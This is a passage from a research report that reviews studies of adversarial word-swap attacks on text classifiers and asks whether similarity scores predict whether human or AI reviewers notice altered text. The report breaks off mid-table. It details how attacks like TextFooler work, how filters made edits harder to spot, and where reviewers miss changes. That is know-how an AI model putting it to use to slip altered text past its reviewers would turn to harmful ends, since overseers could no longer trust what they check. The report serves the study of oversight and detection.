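Averaging several ratings of each edit reduces the noise. If a single rating has reliability *ρ*, the average of *k* ratings has reliability *kρ*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*). For example, if *ρ* is 0.3, averaging ten ratings raises the reliability to 0.81.

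| Edits and ratings | Correlation | Higher-scoring edit of two also gets the better judgement (%) | Edits needed to detect the correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full range, no noise | 0.70 | 75 | 14 |
| Narrow range, no noise | 0.19 | 56 | 210 |
| Narrow range, ten ratings each | 0.17 | 56 | 260 |
| Narrow range, one rating each | 0.11 | 53 | 700 |

The last two columns assume bell-shaped distributions, so they are approximate. The final column gives the number of edits a study needs for an 80 percent chance of a statistically significant result. A study that collected one rating for each of 100 high-scoring edits would probably find no relationship, even though the metric works well across the full range.

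A metric whose scores correlate weakly with human judgement among high-scoring edits may still easily separate careful edits from ruined texts, so the weak correlation doesn't prove that the metric is bad. But whatever the reason for the weak correlation, the metric is little help to a researcher who only chooses between edits scoring above 0.9. The higher-scoring of two such edits is the better one 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss.

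Mathur and colleagues found the same ambiguity when comparing translation programs of similar quality. Some metrics correlated weakly with human ratings, but there were typically only 10 to 15 programs per language pair, so the researchers could not tell whether the metrics were unreliable or the weak correlations were noise. Outliers have the opposite effect to range restriction because they widen the range.

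Range restriction also cannot explain every failure. Under the formula's assumptions, it can shrink a correlation towards zero but cannot reverse its sign. When broken texts reliably score higher than faithful ones, as texts with changed quantities did in Frias's audit of a safety check, something else is wrong with the score.

### Which measures track meaning in altered text

In 2019, researchers began to check metrics this way on deliberately altered text. In *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, Michel, Li and colleagues (2019) changed one to three words in each of 900 French sentences to make a program translate them worse. In a third of the sentences, each new word could be any word. In another third, it had to be one of the old word's ten nearest neighbours in the translation program's embeddings. In the rest, they mostly swapped letters within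 the word.

French speakers then rated how close each altered sentence was in meaning to the original, from 0 to 5. chrF, which counts shared character sequences, had a correlation of 0.59 with their ratings, compared with 0.44 for METEOR, which matches words and their synonyms, and 0.42 for BLEU. Michel and colleagues did not test the cosine between sentence embeddings, so their study cannot show whether it would have done better than chrF.

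They also calculated chrF's correlation within smaller groups. It was 0.49 for sentences with one changed word, 0.59 for two and 0.56 for three. It was about 0.60 for unrestricted and nearest-neighbour swaps but only 0.38 for swapped letters. Range restriction may partly explain this, if sentences with a few scrambled words all keep roughly the same amount of meaning. A researcher who tested only swapped letters would have found a much weaker correlation than the overall one.

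A replacement could be close to the original in embedding space and still change the meaning. One nearest-neighbour swap turned "Pourquoi faire cela ?" ("Why do this?") into "interrogez faire cela ?", replacing "why" with "interrogate".

The rating scale combined meaning and naturalness, two outcomes that this report treats separately. A sentence scored 4 if its meaning was essentially equal but some expressions were unnatural, and 5 only if it was also well formed. A metric could therefore correlate better with the ratings by tracking naturalness as well as meaning, and the correlations do not separate the two effects.

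Michel and colleagues also report that 90 percent of the French pairs rated 4 or 5 had a chrF above 78 on a scale of 100. Someone using 78 as a threshold needs the reverse figure, the share of pairs above 78 that people would rate 4 or 5, which can be much lower. Suppose 100 edits preserve meaning and 300 do not. If 90 percent of the first group and half of the second score above 78, the threshold would accept 90 good edits and 150 bad ones.

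### Fitting a threshold to ratings of meaning

Morris and colleagues, whose test of suspicion gave the d′ of 1.07, also used human ratings to choose a threshold. They first separated four constraints that an altered text may have to meet: keeping the original meaning, staying grammatical, sharing most of its characters with the original, and looking unaltered. "Shall I compare thee to a winter's day?" breaks only the constraint on meaning, and "Shall I compares thee" breaks the one on grammar.

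The constraints on altered text depend on why it was altered. A plagiarist trying to get past a plagiarism checker needs correct grammar. Someone who alters a pirated PDF to evade a filter doesn't need to hide the changes, because the people who download it know about them and don't care.

The researchers then tested TextFooler and GeneticAttack, another attack that swaps words for near-synonyms. They set the pass mark at an average of 4 ("agree") on their five-point scale for preserved meaning. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70. In one text about a film, TextFooler changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". An automatic grammar checker found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50 percent of TextFooler's texts and 32 percent of GeneticAttack's.

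These ratings were noisy. Ten judges rated each pair of texts by choosing one of five answers, and on average only about half of them chose the most common answer.

To find better thresholds, the researchers first showed judges pairs of words and asked whether replacing one with the other generally preserves a sentence's meaning. Based on the answers, they set the minimum cosine similarity between the two words' embeddings at 0.9, compared with 0.5 in TextFooler. Keeping that word threshold fixed, they then generated texts at five minimum sentence similarities, from 0.95 to 0.99, and asked judges whether 100 texts at each level preserved the original meaning. At 0.98, judges agreed on average that they did.

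The average can reach the pass mark even if some texts fall below it, for example if half score 5 and half score 3. The 0.98 threshold also applies only to the sentence encoder the researchers used for this step, since thresholds do not carry over between encoders. TextFooler uses a different encoder.

Morris and colleagues built the two thresholds into a stricter version of TextFooler, called TFAdjusted, and added the grammar checker as a third filter.

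| Texts | Meaning rating, TextFooler | Meaning rating, TFAdjusted | Attack success, TextFooler (%) | Attack success, TFAdjusted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews (IMDB) | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0 | 13.9 |
| Business reviews (Yelp) | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2 | 5.3 |
| Single sentences from film reviews | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6 | 10.6 |

The ratings rose to about the pass mark, though Yelp's was just below it. Attack success fell by at least 71 percentage points on every dataset. Most of TextFooler's apparent success had depended on changes that its own definition of a valid attack should have excluded. For example, TextFooler changed a film's "clever bits" to "clever smithereens", whereas TFAdjusted changed the phrase to "clever traits".

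### Why judges spotted fewer of the adjusted edits

The researchers repeated their test of suspicion on the single sentences only after they had set the thresholds. Judges were right 69.2 percent of the time with TextFooler's edits and 58.8 percent with TFAdjusted's, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

If half of the sentences were again real, an accuracy of 58.8 percent implies a d′ of at least 0.44, compared with at least 1.00 for 69.2 percent. The adjusted edits were harder to spot, but judges could still tell some of them from real sentences. Judges had a similar accuracy, 56.9 percent, on edits made with GeneticAttack's search method for swaps and the same filters.

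This is encouraging for similarity thresholds, but it does not show that a higher score makes an edit less suspicious. The researchers fitted both thresholds to ratings of meaning and never tested how changing them affected suspicion. They introduced the grammar check at the same time, and errors such as "A grates, lanky flick" would make many readers suspicious whatever the similarity score.

TFAdjusted also altered fewer words in each sentence, 11 percent on average, down from 19 percent, so judges had fewer chances to notice something odd. And it succeeded on far fewer sentences, probably those for which a slight edit was enough to change the classifier's prediction. The judges were therefore comparing different sentences as well as different edits.

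The researchers removed the filters one at a time but measured only how often the attack then succeeded. On the film-review sentences, success rose from 10.6 percent to 52.9 percent without the word threshold, 28.7 percent without the sentence threshold and 11.6 percent without the grammar check. The grammar check evidently blocked few attacks that the two thresholds would have let through. It may still have led the program to choose better swaps in the sentences where the attack succeeded. Showing judges the texts from each version would have helped to settle which filter made the edits harder to spot.

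### The chance that a single swap is valid

In *BERT is Robust!*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) took 100 word swaps from each of four attacks and asked judges to rate, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that each swap preserved the meaning. Judges saw each changed word within an 11-word stretch of text. The researchers suggested counting a swap as valid if its average rating reached 5 ("somewhat agree"), or 6 for a stricter standard.

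| Attack | Minimum sentence cosine | Minimum word cosine | Average rating | Rated above 5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 0.878 | 0.5 | 3.47 | 24 |
| PWWS | None | None | 2.70 | 13 |
| BERT-Attack | 0.2 | None | 2.55 | 7 |
| BAE | 0.936 | None | 1.85 | 3 |

BAE had the strictest sentence threshold but the worst word swaps. Like BERT-Attack, it replaces words with ones a language model predicts could fill the gap. These replacements fit the context, but they can be antonyms of the original words. Hauser and colleagues conclude that a high sentence score "is no guarantee for semantic similarity".

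Yet when they pooled all 400 swaps and grouped them by score, the share of valid swaps rose with both the word cosine and the sentence cosine. This is compatible with the comparison of the four attacks, which has only four points and involves attacks that differ in where they get their words as well as in their thresholds. The pooled analysis compares single swaps and is better evidence that the scores carry information about meaning.

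Hauser and colleagues' analysis still cannot show how much the sentence cosine and the word cosine each contribute, because they looked at one score at a time and warn that the two depend on each other. Some of the sentence cosine's apparent success may be due to the word cosine, or the reverse.

Most attacks change several words, and an altered text is valid only if every swap in it is. If each swap has a 24 percent chance of being valid and the swaps are independent, a text with two swaps has a 6 percent chance of being valid, and a text with three has about a 1 percent chance. Hauser and colleagues used the number of swaps in each text to estimate that about 4 percent of TextFooler's successful attacks were valid, and about 1 percent of BAE's. They admit that swaps in the same text are not independent, but argue that the true shares are probably lower, partly because people are less likely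 to accept a sentence with several changes.

They also found a flaw in how TextFooler applied its sentence threshold. After each swap, the program compared the new text with the previous version, not with the original, so small changes could add up to a large one. A cosine of 0.878 corresponds to an angle of about 29 degrees. Two such steps in the same direction make 57 degrees, or a cosine of only 0.54. This may help explain why TextFooler's altered news items had an average similarity of 0.57. When Hauser and colleagues made the program compare every version with the original, its success rate fell from 85 to 25 percent on news items and from 90 to 49 percent on Yelp reviews.

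Hauser and colleagues criticise the thresholds of 0.9 for words and 0.98 for sentences as too strict, because judges accepted some swaps with lower scores. The objection is fair for words, where both studies used the same kind of embeddings. It is weaker for sentences, because their scores came from the Universal Sentence Encoder, while the 0.98 threshold applied to scores from a different encoder. Raising a threshold rejects more valid edits but accepts fewer invalid ones.

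These figures are now mainly of historical interest. The attacks replaced words one at a time, using lists of near neighbours, a dictionary of synonyms or the predictions of an early language model, and often left grammatical errors and unnatural word choices. A current model can rewrite the whole sentence around a change so that it reads naturally. The chance that people accept an edit with a score of 0.9 could be quite different for such rewrites, and researchers would need new ratings to measure it.

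## Whether similarity scores track human suspicion

Three studies collected judgements of suspicion on a larger scale than Morris and colleagues did. Two of them also compared people's answers with automatic metrics, and their results seem to conflict. In one, a similarity score agreed with 77 percent of people's choices about which of two sentences looked altered. In the other, similarity barely correlated with suspicion.

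### Choosing the version that looks altered

The 77 percent comes from the detection task of Merkhofer and colleagues, in which judges picked the more machine-like of two versions of a sentence. Six native English speakers who worked in AI research answered 600 of these questions for scientific abstracts and 600 for Reddit. Either the two versions came from different editing programs, or one was the unlabeled original.

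The programs differed greatly in quality. Besides the ones that used look-alike characters and round-trip translation, one swapped up to three letters for unlikely ones, and another replaced a single word with a paraphrase chosen by embedding similarity. The last two were neural networks that rewrote the whole sentence, often badly. One turned a sentence about electron spin into a statement about "a lower amount of the joule injection injection".

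To test a metric, the researchers scored both versions with it and predicted that judges would pick the one with the worse score as altered. Random guesses would be right half the time.

| Measure | Agreement on which version looks altered (%) | Needs the original? |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTaScore (BERTScore with a different language model) | 78.9 | Yes |
| BERTScore | 76.9 | Yes |
| Cosine of Sentence-BERT embeddings | 76.6 | Yes |
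| chrF | 75.8 | Yes |
| Edit distance | 75.0 | Yes |
| Word probabilities from RoBERTa, with context | 68.8 | No |
| Word probabilities from GPT-2, with context | 66.5 | No |
| Probabilities from counts of five-word sequences | 56.7 | No |

Sentence-BERT, an encoder trained to compare whole sentences, did barely better than a count of changed characters. Its answers still matched a judge's about as often as another judge's did, and two judges gave the same answer about 76 percent of the time. On the questions that all six judges answered, a judge gave the most common answer 84.3 percent of the time. That figure is slightly inflated because each judge's own vote helped decide the most common answer.

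The measures in the last three rows, all forms of surprisal, did worse, but a weighted combination of several reached 72 percent on held-out questions.

### A rule that never reads the sentences

The mix of questions made the task easy for a similarity score. Two-sevenths of the questions paired an edit with the original, which always scores 1. The edit therefore always scores lower and is marked as the altered version, and judges also chose it 95.1 percent of the time. Without those questions, agreement works out at about 69 percent for Sentence-BERT and about 61 percent for the best single language model.

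The two rewriting networks also lost most of their comparisons with the other four programs. The published win rates imply that judges found the networks' version more machine-like about 81 percent of the time. So consider a rule that knows only where each version came from. It prefers the original to any edit and the four lighter programs to the two networks, and otherwise tosses a coin. The six programs and the original make 21 possible pairings. Of these, 6 include the original, 8 set a lighter program against a network, and 7 do neither. The rule's expected agreement with the judges is

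(6 × 0.951 + 8 × 0.81 + 7 × 0.5) / 21 ≈ 0.75.

This equals the result for edit distance and is less than two points below Sentence-BERT's. The metrics may do more than this rule, but a metric could reach 77 percent agreement with almost no ability to identify which of two careful edits is more noticeable.

A similarity score also cannot predict when an edit will look more natural than the original, since no edit can score above the original's own score of 1. Judges preferred the edit in 101 of 2,054 choices between the two. Language models could in principle predict these cases, but they did so poorly. Their best F1 score was 0.24, where 1 would mean finding every case without a false alarm.

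Nearly all the edits were easy to spot beside the original. Even the single-word paraphrases were chosen over the originals only 3 to 4 percent of the time. Picking out the edit 95.1 percent of the time corresponds to a d′ of about 2.3, because d′ is √2 × z(share correct) when a reader chooses between two texts. Morris and colleagues' judges, who saw one sentence at a time, had a d′ of 1.07, less than half as high, but the programs and judges also differed.

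### What makes a single text suspicious

*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) surveyed 378 people about nine attacks that replace words in film and business reviews of up to 50 words. Each person read five altered and five original reviews, never two versions of the same one. They classified each review as positive or negative, judged its grammar and clarity, and said whether a human had written it or a computer had altered it.

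People flagged 60.3 percent of the altered texts and 21.4 percent of the originals. The rate for altered texts ranged from 46.5 percent for a faster version of GeneticAttack to 68.5 percent for the PSO attack.

Readers who flagged a text then marked the words they thought had been changed. They found 45 percent of the changed words in those texts, or about 27 percent of all the changed words if we assume they would have found none in the texts they didn't flag. In a separate task, people were told how many words had changed and had to pick that many. They found 52 percent, while picking at random would have found a little over 20 percent because the attacks had changed so many words.

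People were more suspicious of texts in which a larger share of the words had been changed. A similarity score would usually predict this, because replacing more words tends to move a text further from its original. But suspicion also depended heavily on how clear people found the text.

| Clarity of the altered text | Flagged as computer-altered (%) |
|---|---|
| Not clear | 86.8 |
| Barely clear | 75.7 |
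| Almost clear | 56.7 |
| Very clear | 25.5 |

People flagged very clear altered texts only slightly more often than they flagged all originals. The fair comparison would be with very clear originals, which people probably flagged less often than other originals, but the gap is still small compared with the differences in the table. An alteration can leave a sentence perfectly clear, as changing Mrs Hale's dose to 8 mg does.

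Dyrmishi and colleagues asked people to compare altered texts with their originals and rate how well the meaning survived, which is the judgement that similarity scores predict best. They did not correlate similarity scores with suspicion. Across the nine attacks' averages, the share of texts people flagged correlated at −0.79 with clarity but only −0.15 with preserved meaning. BAE and CLARE preserved meaning worst, scoring 1.7 out of 4 each, yet people flagged their texts less often than those of any other attack except the faster GeneticAttack.

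Nine averages are too few for a precise estimate, but BAE and CLARE suggest a reason for the difference. Both take their words from a language model's predictions, so their edits can read well while changing what the text says. BERT-Attack uses the same approach, but people still flagged 63.9 percent of its texts.

The study also concludes, surprisingly, that grammar errors do not make readers suspicious, but this may be a mistake. In its table, people flagged 44.6 percent of the altered texts marked "yes" for grammar and 73.0 percent of those marked "no". The paper takes "yes" to mean that a text contained errors. But participants were asked whether the text *respected* grammar rules, so "yes" should mean that it had none. On that reading, people were more suspicious of texts they thought ungrammatical. This would also explain why people seemed to report fewer errors as attacks changed more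 words, while an automatic checker found more.

### Grading suspicion from 1 to 5

The near-zero correlations come from *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans* (Tonni, Faustini and Dras, 2025). The researchers took 603 sentences from film reviews and used four attacks to make four altered versions of each, for a total of 3,015 sentences including the originals. Crowd workers saw one sentence at a time and rated it from 1, "very confident" that a human had written it without computer alteration, to 5, very confident that a computer had altered it. Most sentences received one rating, and 315 received three.

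The researchers then compared these ratings with metrics of similarity to the original text. If edits that stay close to the original are harder to notice, the correlations should be strongly negative. They were −0.09 for BERTScore, −0.06 for BLEU and −0.14 for BLEURT, a metric trained on people's ratings of translations. The correlation was 0.02 for MeaningBERT, a neural metric designed to measure how well meaning is preserved.

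The study did not test the cosine between sentence embeddings. This omission is unlikely to explain why its results conflict with those of Merkhofer and colleagues, because in their tests BERTScore matched people's choices about as well as the Sentence-BERT cosine did.

Averages for the four attacks show where the metrics went wrong. The shared-words column gives ROUGE-1, which measures the word overlap between two texts. The last column counts ratings of 4 and 5 as flags. People flagged 17.1 percent of the originals.

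| Attack | Type of edit | Words shared with original (%) | BERTScore | BLEURT | Flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruthi | Misspellings | 94 | 0.985 | 0.13 | 30.0 |
| BAE | Words predicted from context | 93 | 0.984 | 0.16 | 35.3 |
| TextFooler | Near-synonyms | 92 | 0.986 | 0.45 | 21.2 |
| GeneticAttack | Near-synonyms | 88 | 0.985 | 0.49 | 21.6 |

GeneticAttack changed the most words but was among the least suspicious attacks, while Pruthi changed the fewest and raised more suspicion. Word overlap would therefore rank the attacks by suspicion almost backwards. BERTScore hardly distinguishes them. BLEURT separates the two more suspicious attacks from the other two, which fits with it having the strongest correlation of the metrics tested.

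BAE was the most suspicious of these attacks but one of the least suspicious in Dyrmishi and colleagues' survey. Tonni and colleagues say they don't know why. The ranking evidently depends on the details of the test.

### Training a model to predict suspicion

Tonni and colleagues also trained models to predict the ratings. On the 315 sentences with three ratings, the best model's predictions had a correlation of 0.515 with the median rating. This model averaged the predictions of a language model that read the sentence and a second model that used 322 numerical features. The features included the share of words changed, the number of grammar errors and a suspicion score from GPT-4. The language model alone reached a correlation of 0.396.

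A correlation of 0.515 accounts for about 27 percent of the variation in the ratings, far more than any similarity metric did. But the predictor's correlation was much higher on original sentences (0.50) and misspellings (0.49) than on edits by TextFooler (0.37), GeneticAttack (0.22) and BAE (0.15).

A version trained only on ratings of unaltered sentences reached 0.30 across the whole test set, better than versions trained only on sentences from any single attack. Much of what people find suspicious must therefore also be present in ordinary human writing. One original review in Morris and colleagues' data begins "a formula family tearjerker told with a heavy irish brogue". Five of ten judges thought a computer had altered it, the same number as for TextFooler's version.

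### How well readers told altered from unaltered text

None of these studies reports d′, but their published rates are enough to calculate it.

| Study and edits | Altered texts flagged (%) | Originals flagged (%) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues, TextFooler | 57.0 | 18.6 | 1.07 |
| Dyrmishi and colleagues, nine attacks | 60.3 | 21.4 | 1.05 |
| Dyrmishi and colleagues, TextFooler only | 61.5 | 21.4 | 1.08 |
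| Tonni and colleagues, four attacks | 27.0 | 17.1 | 0.34 |
| Tonni and colleagues, TextFooler only | 21.2 | 17.1 | 0.15 |

Readers raised false alarms at similar rates in all three studies, so the studies differ mainly in how many altered texts readers caught. This difference remains when the comparison is limited to TextFooler. All three studies used film reviews, but in the study with the lowest values, readers could barely tell TextFooler's sentences from the originals.

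The rating scale doesn't explain the gap. Counting only ratings of 5 as flags gives a d′ of 0.49 for the four attacks together, and counting ratings of 2 or higher gives 0.26. Tonni and colleagues point out that under the second rule, readers flag about 70 percent of altered texts, closer to the 60 percent in the earlier survey. But they also flag 61 percent of the originals, so the hit rates look more alike only because the rule makes readers appear ready to flag most texts, altered or not.

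A likelier reason is that the edits were lighter. TextFooler's sentences shared about 92 percent of their words with the originals in this study, but it changed 19 percent of the words in Morris and colleagues' film-review sentences. Dyrmishi and colleagues deliberately included heavily altered texts, and a third of the TextFooler texts their readers judged had 35 to 40 percent of the words changed. But d′ is almost the same in the Morris and Dyrmishi studies, even though the amount of change differed, so lighter editing cannot be the whole explanation.

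How closely people read may also matter. Participants in Dyrmishi and colleagues' study considered the sentiment, grammar and clarity of each of ten texts before giving a verdict. The crowd workers who graded suspicion worked through batches of 53 sentences and gave each sentence a single rating.

Expectations about how common alterations were had less effect on readers' ability to spot them. In the graded study, four-fifths of the sentences were altered, but readers didn't know this. In a smaller survey of 750 sentences, the researchers told readers that most were altered. Readers then gave ratings of 4 or 5 to 31 percent of altered sentences and 26 percent of originals. Both rates were higher than in the graded study, but d′ was only 0.16. With about 150 originals, the survey can't show that the information made readers worse at the task, but there is no sign that the information made them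 better.

### How 77 percent agreement fits with a correlation near zero

One result is a share of choices and the other is a correlation, so they need a common scale. If scores and judgements follow bell curves, a correlation of size *r* means that the two agree on the order of a random pair with probability

1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π, with the angle in radians.

BERTScore's correlation with suspicion is −0.09, which is equivalent to 53 percent agreement about which of two texts is more suspicious. The gap to explain is therefore between 77 and 53 percent.

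The two studies' results differ partly because only one included crude edits. Merkhofer and colleagues compared originals, one-word changes and garbled rewrites, which similarity scores separate easily. Leaving out the originals lowers the agreement to about 69 percent. The four attacks in the graded study all made limited changes to single words, and their average BERTScores lay between 0.984 and 0.986. A range this narrow would weaken the correlation even if BERTScore predicted suspicion well over a wider range.

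Oddness in the original sentence also affects the two tasks differently. When readers choose between two versions of the same sentence, both versions share any oddness in the original, so it doesn't sway the choice. It does affect ratings of separate sentences. For example, if one film critic writes plainly and another is fond of phrases like "saccharine thrust", readers may find the second critic's unaltered prose more suspicious than an altered sentence by the first. A measure of distance from the original cannot capture this.

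Noise in the ratings weakens the correlation further. Three people rated each of the 315 sentences, and all three gave the same rating for 43 of them. Drawing ratings at random from the overall distribution would produce about 25 such matches. The spread of the ratings suggests a reliability of roughly 0.24 for a single rating, meaning only about a quarter of the variation reflects real differences between sentences. Correcting for this would about double the correlations, but they would still be weak, at −0.2 for BERTScore and −0.3 for BLEURT.

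The readers' ratings also correlated only weakly with whether a sentence had been altered (0.12, calculated from the published counts). A perfect detector of alterations would therefore have had a correlation of only 0.12 with these readers' suspicion, about the same size as BERTScore's and BLEURT's. The near-zero results partly reflect how rarely the readers noticed the edits.

The studies are therefore compatible. Similarity scores can separate mangled sentences from lightly edited ones, and readers notice that difference too. Among edits of similar quality, there is little evidence that readers find the higher-scoring ones less suspicious. Between different kinds of edit, such as misspellings and synonyms, the more suspicious edit can score higher. A researcher who compares a cosine similarity of 0.97 with one of 0.95 is usually making one of these last two comparisons.

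Neither study tested whether cosine similarity predicts suspicion when the quality of the edits and the oddness of the original sentence are held constant. That test would require many competent edits of the same sentence, several readers for each edit, and a separate analysis for each kind of change.

### Closeness as people judge it

People's judgments of how close two texts are may predict suspicion better than automatic metrics do. *Some Odd Adversarial Perturbations and the Notion of Adversarial Closeness* (Tonni, Faustini and Dras, 2025) reused TextFooler's 603 film-review sentences from the graded study. This time, crowd workers saw each sentence beside its original, with the changed words in colour, and rated the pair from 1 ("very close") to 5 ("very different"). These ratings correlated at 0.58 with the earlier suspicion ratings.

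The correlation of 0.58 between the two kinds of rating is much stronger than any automatic metric achieved, but surprisingly high for such noisy data. The correlation between two independent sets of ratings is not expected to exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities. Based on how much raters disagreed in the two studies, that limit is roughly 0.3 for single ratings. The correlation may be higher because some of the same people gave both kinds of rating, or because this estimate of the noise is too rough. The result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

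If the relationship is real, it could be because people don't judge closeness by meaning alone. A strange replacement may seem to them both far from the original word and out of place in the sentence. In one customer review, TextFooler changed cables imported "from the us and china" to yarn "from the us and porcelain", and the rater gave the pair the worst possible score.

Readers' suspicion of a sentence can still differ from their rating of its closeness to the original. When "a markedly inactive film" became "a markedly idling film", the closeness rating was 1, but a reader without the original had rated the new sentence 4 for suspicion, "probably altered". More often, people considered a change substantial when they saw the original, but readers who saw only the result did not find it suspicious. Without the original, readers rated 69 percent of TextFooler's sentences 1 or 2 for suspicion,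 meaning that a human had probably or certainly written them. With the original in view, they rated only 42 percent of the same sentences 1 or 2 for closeness.

The study also examined which edits seemed most distant, using 1,800 pairs of customer reviews. The average rating was 2.82 overall and 3.12 for the 100 pairs in which TextFooler had changed the name of a person, place or organisation. Pairs with a wrong word form, such as "technician" for "technical", averaged 2.84, and pairs with a foreign word averaged 2.78, though there were only 22 of them. Only the effect of names was statistically reliable. Together, the three kinds of change explained less than 1 percent of the variation in the ratings.

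Tonni and colleagues then took the 449 pairs with the worst ratings and generated new edits that avoided all three kinds of change. Ratings improved for 247 of them. Some of that improvement would probably have happened without the new edits, because when single ratings are this noisy, pairs chosen for their bad ratings tend to get better ones when rated again.

### Edits written by current models

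*Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues, 2026) tested whole-text revisions by recent language models on 214 regular LinkedIn users. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the much smaller Gemma3:4b each revised six posts from before 2020, using four prompts per post. The shortest prompt was "Refine this post." The longest also asked for an idea that the original post did not contain.

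Each participant read one original and three altered posts, all from different sources. They first rated how trustworthy and transparent the posts seemed. Later they saw the posts again and rated how strongly they agreed that a human had written each one without AI.

Participants had some ability to recognise the altered posts, although Joos and colleagues describe the resulting accuracy of 49 percent as near chance. Participants recognised 43 percent of the altered posts and wrongly attributed 48 of the 214 originals, or 22 percent, to AI, which gives a d′ of about 0.58. They called 144 of the originals human and were undecided about the rest. Their accuracy was low largely because they tended to assume that a human had written a post. Three-quarters of the posts were altered, so calling every post human would have scored 25 percent, while calling every post altered would have scored 75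 percent.

More detailed prompts made the alterations easier to detect, even when they included an instruction not to sound like AI. Detection also varied between the two models. Participants may have been reacting to a recognisable AI style instead of to a particular change. Noticing that style would help an overseer tell whether a model has rewritten a document, but not find a wrong dose in a document that a model wrote legitimately.

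*Can Humans Tell?* (2026) offers even less direct evidence about edits. It collected 2,318 judgements of news text and found that people could not distinguish human writing from the output of six families of language models. The machine-written texts were written entirely by models, so readers could not compare an edit with human writing around it.

Joos and colleagues calculated cosine similarity on a separate set of 99 posts, which they used to choose the models. The average similarity in this set stayed comparatively stable even though the models generally made posts longer and added paragraphs and punctuation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed a set of eight text measures, such as length and formatting, by an average of 76 percent. Readers might well notice such changes in a familiar kind of post even if the cosine barely changes. The researchers did not compare each altered post's cosine with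 how often participants recognised the post, so their experiment doesn't show whether the score predicts suspicion for edits like these.

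## What AI reviewers notice

Many reviewers are now language models. A model might compare a new version of Mrs Hale's care plan with the old one, read the plan on its own, or continue from its own earlier notes after someone has altered them. Each of these tasks needs separate evidence, just as review with and without the original does for people. Testing models is also harder because most experiments ask for a score or a verdict, and a model that passes an altered text may have missed the change or noticed it and judged it harmless.

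### How much one changed sentence counts

In *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks*, Aksoy, Sabrio and colleagues (2026) took Wikipedia articles and altered one sentence in each by inserting "not", replacing a name, or swapping "and" with "or". They surrounded that sentence with up to nine others on each side, taken from either the same article or an unrelated one. Seven models received the original and altered versions of each text and rated how similar they were in meaning, from 0 to 100. The models were three versions of GPT-5.6 (Luna, Terra and Sol), Claude 5 Sonnet, Gemini 3.7 Flash, Gemma 4 and the older GPT-4o.

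All seven models lowered their scores most for the inserted "not", less for the replaced name, and least for the swap between "and" and "or". They agreed much less on how much the scores for these edits differed. When the surrounding sentences came from the same article, the average score was lower for negation than for and/or swaps by 37 points for GPT-4o, 15 for Gemma, and only 5 or 6 for the three GPT-5.6 models.

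Encoders treat negation very differently from the AI models. Cao found that they often score a negated sentence as more similar to the original than a paraphrase. When the text was a single sentence, the AI models' average score for a sentence and its negation ranged from 18 (GPT-4o and Gemma) to 52 (Sol). The two scales are not directly comparable, but a judge that rates negation as the worst of three edits will often disagree with such an encoder about which edits are subtle. Aksoy and colleagues caution that their negation always inserted the word "not", so the models could have reacted to that word without working out what the sentence now meant.

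Every model's scores rose as the text grew longer. Aksoy and colleagues compared the rise with a benchmark in which altering one of *k* sentences lowers the text's score by 1/*k*. The dilution formula gives the same line if the sentences have nothing in common with each other (*c* = 0) and the new sentence has nothing in common with the old one (*r* = 0). Averaged over the three edits, the scores from Terra, Sol and Gemini stayed above the benchmark at every length. GPT-4o's scores fell below it at nearly every length, so it deducted more than one sentence's share of the score for one altered sentence. With the values used earlier (*c* = 0.3 and *r* = 0.5), the formula gives 0.986 for a text of ten sentences, far above the benchmark of 0.9.

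A fixed cut-off is as unreliable with these judges as it is with encoders. When one sentence was negated in texts of 15 to 19 sentences, Sol scored 99 percent of the pairs at 90 or above, while GPT-4o scored only 16 percent that high.

### A high score can hide a noticed change

These scores measure how much a change counts. Aksoy and colleagues did not ask the models whether they had detected a change, and a high similarity score does not show that they missed it. In one of their tests of different instructions, they gave Gemma the STS rating scale, stretched to run from 0 to 100, which reserves its top band for "completely equivalent" texts. Gemma put 75 percent of the and/or swaps in that band, but it had apparently detected a difference and rated it as minor. Its most common score for the swaps was 98, whereas it gave 100 to more than 99 percent of identical pairs.

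The instructions also changed the scores. Gemma's average score for negation was 81 with the original prompt, 91 when the researchers removed the descriptions of the scoring bands, and 64 with the STS scale. The order of the three edits stayed the same with all three prompts.

To make the comparison more objective, another prompt had Gemma break each text into facts, each with a subject, a relation and an object, and a program then measured how far the two lists overlapped. Identical documents averaged only 58, because Gemma worded the same fact differently from one pass to the next. An altered pair outscored an identical pair of the same length 37 to 41 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Without the identical pairs, an experimenter might have mistaken the low scores for great sensitivity.

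The position of the altered sentence made little difference to most of the models, but GPT-4o and Gemma deducted up to 5.3 and 6.0 more points, respectively, when it came in the first half of the text. This effect depended on the prompt, since Gemma's position bias for negation fell from 6.0 points to 0.9 without the scoring bands.

The surrounding text had a more general effect. In 19 of the 21 combinations of model and edit, scores were higher, by up to 9.7 points, when the neighbouring sentences came from an unrelated article. Aksoy and colleagues suggest this is because related sentences can contradict the altered one. For example, the statement that O'Hare airport is not busier than Midway conflicts with a text describing O'Hare as an airline hub, but it hardly matters in an article about the film *Goodfellas*. By contrast, people in the semantic-illusion experiments tended to miss a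 wrong word more often when it suited the topic. The comparison is loose because those readers had no original to check against.

### Accepting and rejecting edits

Yes-or-no verdicts are easier to convert into hit and false-alarm rates. In *Decodability Is Not Validity*, Klein (2026) needed pairs of texts that differed in only one respect, and used AI judges to discard bad pairs. For product reviews, the judges were Qwen3.8-27B and gpt-oss-120b. Each saw the original and edited reviews in random order, without being told which was which, and answered questions about changes in opinion, fluency and other aspects of meaning. To check the judges, Klein took edits that both had accepted and added one error to each.

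The table gives the results for one set of reviews, with 50 texts per planted error. It also includes about 600 harmless edits that replaced neutral words with synonyms.

| Change | Rejected by Qwen (%) | Rejected by gpt-oss (%) | Rejected by at least one (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
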